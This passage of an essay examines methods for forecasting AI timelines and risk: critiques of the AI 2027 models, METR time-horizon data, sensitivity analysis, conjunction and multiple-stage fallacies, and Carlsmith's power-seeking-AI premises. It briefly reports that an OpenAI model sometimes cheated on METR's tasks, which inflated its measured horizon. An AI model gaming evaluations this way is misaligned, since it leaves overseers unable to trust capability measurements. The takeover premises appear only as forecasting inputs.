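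### What the write-up said and what the code did

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps model fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80 per cent range of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching a score of 1.5. Titotal could find no use of this curve in the simulation. Instead, each forecaster had entered his own range, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

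Titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after learning that a table in the write-up gave the forecasters' own ranges. The AI Futures Project agreed that the text had been unclear and added a sentence saying the fitted curve had informed the dates but not determined them. It defended the adjustments themselves. Lifland, for example, had widened the range because he thought the fitted curve allowed for too little uncertainty.

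The forecasters also guessed where their fitted S-curve would level off, assuming a maximum score of about 2. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data instead, the curve implied that AI had already nearly reached its highest possible score. Titotal didn't believe that result either, but used it to show that you can't tell from early data where an S-curve will flatten. The write-up said that changing the maximum made little difference, but the forecasters had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The forecasters clarified that sentence about the maximum and later dropped RE-Bench from their new model, agreeing that it had served little purpose.

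A graph on the AI 2027 website showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo shared versions of it online as new AI systems appeared to confirm the trend, but neither timing model had produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, compared with 10 per cent in the model. The forecasters later discovered that a bug had also given the curve a different shape from the one they intended. They apologised, labelled the graph properly and added paths from the real simulation.

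They also pointed out that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical path from their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Comparing new AI systems with that path instead would therefore have made the evidence for early dates look stronger. This is a good answer to any suspicion that they drew the graph to exaggerate their case, but it doesn't help readers who trusted the curve because they thought it was the output of a calculation.

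### Six curves through the same data

Titotal's broadest objection is that METR's data are consistent with too many different futures, which would be a problem even for a model without mistakes. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 measurements then available. Both fit the measurements almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

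Titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed.

| Story behind the curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
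| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The long-run trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

Some of these curves fit only if the reader accepts a reason for ignoring certain measurements, such as the oldest ones. Titotal endorsed none of the curves and didn't think they were equally likely.

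The AI Futures Project said it agreed with and liked this part of the critique. Zvi also agreed, and thought that most AI forecasts, including this one, understate their uncertainty. He added that the uncertainty applies to both earlier and later dates, so a wider range also gives more probability to very early ones.

More data hasn't settled the choice. Korenblit fitted a bent trend line to METR's results and found that growth became much steeper in early 2024. A standard method for weighting models gave the bent line 64 per cent and a straight line 36 per cent, but Korenblit called this only a lean because the two fitted almost equally well. A bend followed by steady growth would support the "faster pace continues" row, not the accelerating curve.

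Titotal concluded that forecasters should use simple models, because 11 measurements can't support six adjustable numbers, let alone fourteen. The forecasters replied that they value simplicity, but that if they left out an important factor, such as AI's help with research, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards. They didn't estimate most of their inputs from the 11 measurements. That protects the model from overfitting, in which a curve follows random noise in the data, but it also confirms that most of the inputs came from judgement.

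### How far two simple choices move a date

The choice of period matters even for a modeller who rejects acceleration and just extends METR's trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is a convenient starting point. Going from there to a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, takes log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports three doubling times from the same series of measurements, depending on where the trend starts.

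| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.75 years |

The starting year alone therefore moves the date by about two years. A forecaster who thinks new training methods changed the pace in 2024 will choose the first row, and one who thinks the recent speed-up is temporary will choose the last. METR published these doubling times before a correction in March 2026 that lowered the horizons of recent models, so the shorter ones may be slightly too short.

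The other choice is the horizon that an AI needs. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one, which makes the forecast about six months earlier if the horizon doubles every four months. At METR's slowest doubling time, the same cut would make it ten months earlier. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, starting at four months from a horizon of 16 hours, the difference would be only about three months. People who believe in strong acceleration therefore have less reason to argue about the required horizon, because they expect AI to pass through the long horizons so quickly.

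### Judgement inside the measurements

METR's measurements are the firmest part of these forecasts, but they also depend on modelling choices. The March correction fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The same analysis suggested that 80 per cent horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent higher, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent.

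The modeller's choices matter more as AI completes more of the tasks, because few difficult ones remain to show where it fails. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set, 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. With this set, the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set.

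*How to game the METR plot* raises a similar concern about shorter tasks. It counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which covered the progress of 2025, so a company that trained its AI on similar problems could raise its measured horizon without improving as much on other tasks.

The largest effect came from a question about honesty. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tasks, and gave three values for its time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Which one applies depends on how the tester counts the attempts that involved cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust, but they are useful for comparing the size of different choices. At four months per doubling:

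| Choice | Change in doublings | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| March correction, at its largest | 0.3 | 1.3 months |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon, three years to one | 1.6 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours to 71 | 2.7 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours to 270 | 4.6 | 18 months |

A forecaster who fits a trend to many models would see a smaller shift than the last two rows show, because one model has limited influence on the line. But a forecaster who relied only on the newest measurement could move a forecast by a year and a half without changing any assumption about the future. The METR author who discussed the limits of time horizons thinks many people overstate the precision of these measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

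### Three ways to test a model's sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input or assumption to see how much the result changes. The simplest version changes one input at a time. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* describes such a test of the AI Futures Model. The test varies d, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. A d of 0.92 makes each doubling 8 per cent easier than the last, and a d of 1 makes them all equally hard.

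| Settings | d | Date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Model's defaults | 0.92 | July 2034 |
| Model's defaults | 1 | After 2045 |
| Settings chosen to match AI 2027 | 0.85 | December 2027 |
| Settings chosen to match AI 2027 | 1 | November 2034 |

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that d is the most important input in the model. Changing it moves the date by about seven years in one case and more than eleven in the other, far more than any revision that followed new measurements of AI. The forecasters have since reduced the model's reliance on time horizons, so the August 2026 version may depend less on d.

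Changing one input at a time misses how inputs act together. In the curve from titotal's critique, raising T from 4.5 to 7 months delays the point where the curve reaches infinity by 25 months, and halving α delays it by 45. Doing both delays it by 95 months, which is more than the 70-month sum of the separate delays. A forecaster who believes in steady growth might also choose a different required horizon, so changing d alone may represent a combination of views that nobody holds.

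Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together across their ranges and works out how much each contributes to the spread of results. A common measure for input Xᵢ and forecast date Y is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The numerator is how much the average date varies as Xᵢ changes, and the denominator is the total variance of the date. If S for the doubling time is 0.4, learning the true doubling time would remove about 40 per cent of that variance on average. In some simulated futures an automated coder never arrives, which leaves the variance of the date undefined, so an analyst may need to study the chance of arrival by a certain year instead.

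The result of a global sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges the modeller chooses for the inputs. The original AI 2027 model fixed α at 10 per cent, so a global analysis would have given it a score of zero, even though changing it could move the forecast date by years. Fixing an uncertain number also makes the results of an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation look more certain.

Structural sensitivity analysis changes the equations themselves. Titotal's six curves are an informal example, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a more formal one. It reanalyses METR's results with a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability. Four shapes of growth fitted the data equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI reached a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95 per cent probability. With one form of accelerating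 growth, the range was July 2028 to March 2032. The first range alone understates the uncertainty, since it spans about two and a half years and the two together span more than five. The reanalysis also estimates that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten, far more than the 20 per cent METR suggested.

A structural test can compare only structures someone has thought of, and it doesn't show how much weight each deserves. When all the curves fit the data equally well, the data can't determine the weights, so forecasters have to rely on arguments such as the one about infinite horizons.

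### Acting on a flawed model

Titotal objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on the timing model, and advised them to look for plans that would work despite extreme uncertainty about AI. Titotal wrote that physicists expect a model to have strong theoretical support or a good record of matching data before anyone acts on it.

Lifland answered that people can't put off every decision until such a model exists. Someone considering law school has to pay for it now and earn the money back over decades, which makes less sense if AI will soon do most legal work. She may think AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before she graduates and decide the risk is worth taking. If she refuses to think about AGI at all, she is in effect assuming it is far away. Lifland thinks an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

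He agreed with the advice to prepare for extreme uncertainty but found it hard to apply without numbers. If "extreme uncertainty" means that AGI is equally likely in each of the next thousand years, the chance of it arriving during a three-year degree is 0.3 per cent. If it means giving some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, many of whom expect AGI soon, the chance is much higher. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, suggested a version of the advice that doesn't need a single probability. The planner considers a set of reasonable probabilities and picks the plan whose worst expected result is least bad. The commenter thought a model would still help by narrowing the set.

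Zvi also defended publishing the model, and thought that most other claims about the future of AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny. But he accepted that being the best available forecast isn't enough, because the best of a poor group can still mislead. He judged this one good enough to be useful.

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Corrections to the time-horizon model cut its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55 to 30 per cent. A company that would prepare for anything above 10 per cent should have prepared either way. A student who would leave university only if the chance was above 50 per cent would have left because of mistakes in the model. Titotal's warning is strongest for major choices like the student's, which are hard to reverse and depend on the exact figure.

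### Results that would favour each side

Testing AI on longer tasks could show whether the forecasters are right about acceleration. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. After 14 months, the accelerating curve with α at 10 per cent gives about 270 hours and steady growth gives about 180. The ratio of 1.5 is too small to detect if METR's uncertainty range still reaches 2.3 times the central estimate. After 21 months, the curves give about 2,140 and 610 hours, a ratio of 3.5, and METR could probably tell them apart if it had enough tasks of that length. Researchers would also have to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which could shorten the doublings even if longer tasks don't get easier. Plotting horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time would separate the two causes.

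Neither outcome would settle titotal's wider claim that the modeller's choices decide the result. An analyst could settle it by rerunning the current model with every growth curve that fits the data about equally well. If the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029 stayed between 45 and 60 per cent, the forecasters could fairly say that their conclusion didn't depend on the curve they picked. If it ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, titotal would be right about the model, even if an automated coder arrived exactly when forecast.

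## How added steps and detail change confidence

Titotal could criticise the models behind AI 2027 in detail because the forecasters had written out their steps. But writing out the steps changes how likely an outcome looks, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. The outcome can seem too likely if each event in a story seems to cause the next, or too unlikely if a forecaster multiplies a long list of cautious estimates. Forecasters therefore disagree about whether a detailed sequence improves their judgement or distorts it.

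### Why a longer story can seem more likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

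This can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. For any two events, P(A and B) can't be higher than P(B). Judging the combination more likely is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The table shows this result and two others, all as geometric means. The last row comes from a separate study of 245 students.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
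|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic relations suspended | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In these studies each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may have reminded forecasters of a way for relations to break down that the others had forgotten. In that case the Poland group's estimate could be the better one, and the other group's mistake was failing to think of that possibility. A commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* makes the related point that a mismatch between the two estimates doesn't show which is wrong.

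Forgetting can't explain all of the results, however. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Although the students saw both statements together, 58 per cent chose the second. Another version asked about two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, and only 29 per cent of 90 students made the error. The link between age and heart attacks seems to account for much of the error.

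Scenario forecasts consist largely of events linked by cause and effect. The forecast "the government requires licences for all large training runs by 2030" is at least as likely as "an AI system shuts down a power grid, and the government then requires licences for all large training runs by 2030", because it also covers licences introduced after an election, a spy scandal or years of lobbying. The longer forecast may still sound likelier because it provides a reason.

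Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but warn against using them as the main way to judge probabilities. People tend to think an outcome is more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps than when it is just as probable but could happen in many unlikely ways. They may therefore overestimate a plan's chance of success, because it can fail in dozens of ways. One explanation is that people start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust enough for the number of steps. If each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance, the whole sequence may seem nearly as likely as a single step, but its chance is 53 per cent.

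The effect of added detail applies more to a dated storyline such as AI 2027 than to the probabilities its authors stated, since they never claimed that the whole story was likely. But someone who reads the story may come away more confident in its ending than someone asked only about the ending.

### Listing the ways something could happen

Dividing an outcome into several kinds can also raise the probability people give it. Listing the ways a diplomatic break could happen doesn't change the event, so its probability should stay the same. This is a different mistake from giving a higher probability to a break and an invasion together, which is a narrower event and so can't be more likely than the break alone.

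Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Support is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, because people think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked. Suppose "AI progress stalls before 2035" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't stall" has 8, so a forecaster gives a stall a chance of 2/10, or 20 per cent. The practitioner then lists three possible causes of a stall: a chip shortage, strict regulation and a loss of interest among investors. If these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the total is 3.5, and the chance of a stall rises to 3.5/11.5, or 30 per cent. If the practitioner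 instead lists ways for progress to continue, and their support totals 12, the chance of a stall falls to 2/14, or 14 per cent.

The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed both effects. They also showed that the judged probabilities of two complementary outcomes add up to one, but that with more than two outcomes, the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that even the probabilities of two complementary outcomes sometimes added up to more than one and sometimes to less. A practitioner therefore can't correct for the effect by taking a fixed percentage off every unpacked estimate.

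Imagining detailed scenarios can also distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, including various ways Quebec might leave Canada or stay. Afterwards, they gave higher probabilities to futures they had previously thought unlikely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than one. The effect was stronger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and generally forecast better, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes' open-mindedness seems to make it easier for them to believe each scenario in turn.

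Rescaling probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent doesn't undo the effect of added detail. Suppose an expert first gives slow, steady and fast AI progress 20, 60 and 20 per cent. After reading a vivid scenario of each, she gives 40, 50 and 40 per cent, which adds up to 130. Dividing by 1.3 corrects the total and gives about 31, 38 and 31 per cent, but steady progress has lost more than a third of its original probability. That might be an improvement if she had neglected the extremes before, but we can't tell that from the arithmetic.

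### Several scenarios against overconfidence

Defenders of scenario planning see a benefit in the same effect. People often give ranges that are too narrow, and making unusual futures easier to believe might correct this. Paul Schoemaker tested the idea in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) and found that working with several scenarios led people to widen their ranges. He argued that the method uses the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence.

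Other experiments were less encouraging. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that when people predicted when they would finish a task, their predictions were close to their optimistic scenario, even if they had also described how things could go wrong. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen both their forecasts of product demand and their production decisions.

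These results don't necessarily contradict one another. A person who reads an opposing scenario and dismisses it will keep a narrow range. If she takes it seriously, her range widens, which is an improvement only if it was too narrow before. Her stated probabilities can also become inconsistent while her range improves, as happened to Tetlock's experts. A practitioner who shows AI researchers a slow and a fast scenario should check both the width of their ranges and the sum of their probabilities.

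None of these experiments concerned AI decades ahead, where experts get no early answers to learn from.

### How multiplication lowers a probability

A forecaster who lists necessary steps instead of telling a story risks underestimating the probability of the outcome. The product of the steps' conditional probabilities falls quickly as steps are added, even when each step is likely.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All six steps | All ten steps |
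|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 35% |

A low probability reached by multiplying the probabilities of several steps is right if those inputs are right, but errors in the inputs multiply too. A forecaster who says 0.8 at each of six steps when 0.9 would be right gets about half the correct probability. With ten steps, the result is less than a third of the correct probability. The paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and arrived at 0.4 per cent. Raising each by a tenth of its value, where that would not take it above 100 per cent, would more than double the result.

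The best-known chain of this kind in AI concerns existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith (2021) defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The table compares his estimates with those of a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions) as of May 2023.

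| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | His running product | Superforecasters | Their running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
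| Some AI systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his total to about 5 per cent and said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, which at least doubled the original figure, though his central estimate had already varied up to about 10 per cent.

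### What the reviewers' numbers show

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review his argument. Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities of this kind of catastrophe, from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Seven of these probabilities were below Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent and five were above it.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure. He assigned only 0.1 per cent to the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and 0.5 per cent to the fifth, about humanity losing power. Those two numbers alone reduce the total by a factor of 200,000. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest figure. He merged several premises, leaving three steps at 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. Soares disagreed with Carlsmith about much more than the number of steps,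 but his shorter chain also had fewer steps at which the total could fall.

Most reviewers gave an overall figure close to the product of their answers, so it adds little information. Daniel Kokotajlo, however, gave 65 per cent overall, although his six answers multiply to about 44 per cent. The difference could come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or from his doubts about the method.

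The superforecasters' overall figure was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. In an earlier round, when they worked separately, their median overall figure was 0.3 per cent, lower than the product of their medians, which was about 0.9 per cent. These results do not establish that the six-step method made their answers too low. Multiplying medians is unreliable, because a person who gives a low number to one premise may give a high number to another. A proper test would compare each person's own product with their direct estimate.

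The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Combining their first three answers with his last three gives about 10 per cent, while combining his first three with their last three gives about 0.1 per cent. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, so forecasting skill may not help with it. But even without that premise, Carlsmith's probability that humanity would lose power was about ten times theirs, and debating when powerful AI will arrive would not narrow that gap.

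### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, since things with a 2 per cent chance do happen, but the method had a weakness that could have been seen in advance. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. If the six chances had been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent, the product would have been 14 per cent.

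jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, sets out Yudkowsky's charges and replies to them. The most important is that forecasters multiply probabilities that aren't truly conditional. They may know the rule, but they still find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the earlier steps had really happened.

Multiplying the average probabilities of a scenario's steps can greatly understate its chance when the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose half of all possible futures are careless, and in these each of six steps towards a disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening. The other half are careful, and in these each step has a 50 per cent chance. Each step's average chance is 70 per cent, and multiplying six of these gives 12 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27 per cent. Once five steps have happened, the future is almost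 certainly a careless one, so the sixth step has an 88 per cent chance instead of 70.

Assuming that an earlier step has happened can also make a later step less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting down the systems that caused it, so someone who imagines the fourth of Carlsmith's premises coming true could reasonably lower their estimate for the fifth. Carlsmith gave the fifth only 40 per cent, and said the world might start responding effectively at that point. Forecasters who always raised their later estimates would introduce a new error.

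Yudkowsky's second objection is that a chain of steps leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of only one path. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a forecaster can make an outcome look unlikely by adding steps. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the extreme example of adding factors such as "false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet" (the universe hasn't collapsed into a different physical state). If the forecaster is too cautious to give any factor more than 99 per cent, ten such factors lower the estimate for a certain outcome to about 90 per cent.

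Soares and Lifland thought Carlsmith's argument made survival look too easy because it listed what must go wrong, and they preferred to ask what must go right. If a good outcome needs six successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of a bad outcome is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. If a bad outcome needs six failures, each with an 80 per cent chance, its chance is 26 per cent. Someone who wants a disaster to look likely can add to the list of required successes, just as a sceptic can add to the list of required failures. Which list is appropriate depends on whether one success is enough to stop the disaster or one failure is enough to cause it.

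### In defence of breaking a question down

Yudkowsky's examples included an earlier post by jefftk on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. jefftk replies that every probability in the post was conditional on the earlier steps, and that the alternative routes to revival seemed too unlikely to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he was not looking for a low answer. He admits that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

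Businesses also break questions down to make estimates. jefftk gives the example of conversion funnels, in which a company estimates what share of people pass each stage on the way to becoming customers. He thinks multiplying the shares gives an imperfect estimate, but a much better one than guessing the final figure. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports that experienced forecasters usually break complicated questions into smaller, more manageable pieces.

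The comparison with funnels supports estimating step by step in general more than it supports using the method for AI catastrophe. A company can count how many of last month's visitors opened an account and use the count to correct its estimate. Forecasters can't correct their estimates this way because there is no record of how often trillion-dollar AI failures grow into a loss of human control. The steps still show which judgements the answer depends on.

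Carlsmith offers a different defence, arguing that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly may forget how many things have to happen, which is the error that Tversky and Kahneman found. Some outcomes do need many steps, and the probabilities of those steps multiply whether or not the forecaster lists them.

Both sides can be right because they describe different mistakes. A low product isn't by itself evidence of a fallacy. The charge of fallacy is convincing when the steps share a cause, when other routes to the outcome exist, or when the list includes steps that nobody would have doubted. It is weak when each step is a real obstacle and the forecaster has thought separately about each conditional probability.

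### Checks for a particular forecast

A forecaster can test for both errors by estimating the outcome directly before seeing the steps, then comparing that estimate with the product of the steps' probabilities. The superforecasters' survey included a version of this question. If the direct estimate is 20 per cent and the product is 5 per cent, the forecaster needs to find out why they differ, and averaging them would hide the reason. The forecaster might have missed a route to the outcome, estimated a step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened, or based the direct estimate on one frightening story.

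The practitioner can check for the conjunction fallacy by removing details and asking for the probability again. The chance that AI automates research by 2032 must be at least as high as the chance that it does so after a Chinese company steals an American model. *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each detail came from. If a storyline says that China will start an arms race, the writer should be able to give evidence for China in particular. If he chose China only to give the story a rival, the forecast can say "another country" instead.

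Adding up the probabilities that experts give to all the mutually exclusive outcomes reveals the inflation that Tetlock observed. The practitioner should ask for these probabilities before and after the experts read the scenarios, because the total can be correct even when the experts have shifted probability from one outcome to another.

Merging and splitting steps tests whether the number of steps affects the final estimate. Carlsmith wrote a shorter version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He also reversed the argument and got a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in six premises. Giving the short version to some people and the long one to others would be a fairer test.

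Before estimating how likely a step is if all the earlier steps have happened, a forecaster can write a few sentences explaining why they happened. If the explanation is that companies were careless, the next estimate should assume careless companies. Writing a second explanation also helps, because a single one may just be another persuasive story.

### The missing experiment

These checks can reveal an inconsistency, but not which format leads to more accurate forecasts of AI. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show this. Researchers could recruit several hundred AI specialists and experienced forecasters and choose about fifty questions with answers due within two years, such as whether a government will require licences for large training runs or whether an AI system will pass a certain test. They would randomly give each person one of five formats for each question:

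| Format | What the respondent sees |
|---|---|
| Direct | Only the outcome |
| One story | A causal scenario that ends in the outcome |
| Opposing stories | One scenario that ends in the outcome and one that doesn't |
| Short chain | Three conditional steps, plus space for other routes |
| Long chain | The same route divided into nine steps, plus the same space |

Everyone would finish by giving a probability for the outcome. Those who saw a chain would also estimate the probability of each step. The researchers would multiply each person's step estimates, add the probability of reaching the outcome by other routes, and compare the result with that person's final answer. Some of the people who saw one story would also give a probability for the whole story, so that the researchers could measure the conjunction fallacy.

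If the single story raised estimates for outcomes that mostly didn't happen, scenario writers would have good reason to ask for probabilities before showing anyone the narrative. If it improved accuracy, the direct group had probably been overlooking real possibilities. If the long chain produced lower estimates than the short chain, and they were further from what happened, that would support the criticism that multiplying probabilities across many stages makes the result too low. If the long chain was more accurate than both the short chain and the direct question, that would support people who break forecasts into many parts.

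Two years is much shorter than the period that Carlsmith considers, and a format that works for questions about licences might fail for questions about human extinction. Researchers could add questions about 2050 and check whether the formats moved those answers by similar amounts. They would then know how sensitive long-range forecasts are to the question format, but not which forecast was closest to the truth.

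## How experts are chosen, questioned and combined

A forecaster who wants dates or probabilities from experts has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers. Each decision can shift a forecast of advanced AI by decades. Researchers have developed careful procedures for making these decisions, but they disagree about whether even a good procedure makes experts' answers reliable enough for long-range forecasts.

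### Who counts as an expert

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues invited randomly chosen people at three AI conferences to take a survey. Two of the conferences covered AI research in general, and the third was about human-level AI. The 164 people who completed the survey were about 40 per cent of those who had given an email address. The researchers asked when AI would be able to do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks that people are paid to do.

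*Forecasting Transformative AI* found that people from the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than other respondents. The gap was widest for a single system that could do 99 per cent of tasks. Among people with the same kind of job, region and gender, conference attendees put this date less than half as far away as others did, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Whether someone was a student, an academic, an engineer or an executive made hardly any difference. All these factors together explained at most about 16 per cent of the variation in any forecast, so people with similar backgrounds still disagreed widely.

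Specialists in human-level AI may give earlier dates because they know more about it, but people who already think it is close are also more likely to specialise in it. The survey can't separate these explanations. People outside the field can give early dates too. In an earlier survey by Toby Walsh, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among a group drawn largely from robotics, and 2039 among readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI.

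An expert's employer may also affect their forecast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than those at companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, which is a good reason to ask them, but their careers and often their savings depend on the technology's promise. A practitioner therefore can't assume that the best-informed group is the least biased.

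Surveying more experts gives a more precise estimate of their average view, but it doesn't make them agree. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as in their previous survey. They point out that their confidence interval narrowed because the sample was larger, not because the researchers' predictions had converged.

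Gruetzemacher's team also tried to find out who was good at forecasting by including four questions about the near future, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. They couldn't yet check all the answers, so they singled out the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of 0 or 100 per cent on at least one question, since nobody without inside information should be that certain. Adding this measure to the analysis gave inconclusive results.

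Even with all the answers, four questions would have been too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who correctly gives each of four independent events a 70 per cent chance will see two or fewer happen about 35 per cent of the time. Dropping everyone with such a result would exclude many good forecasters.

### Every task or every occupation

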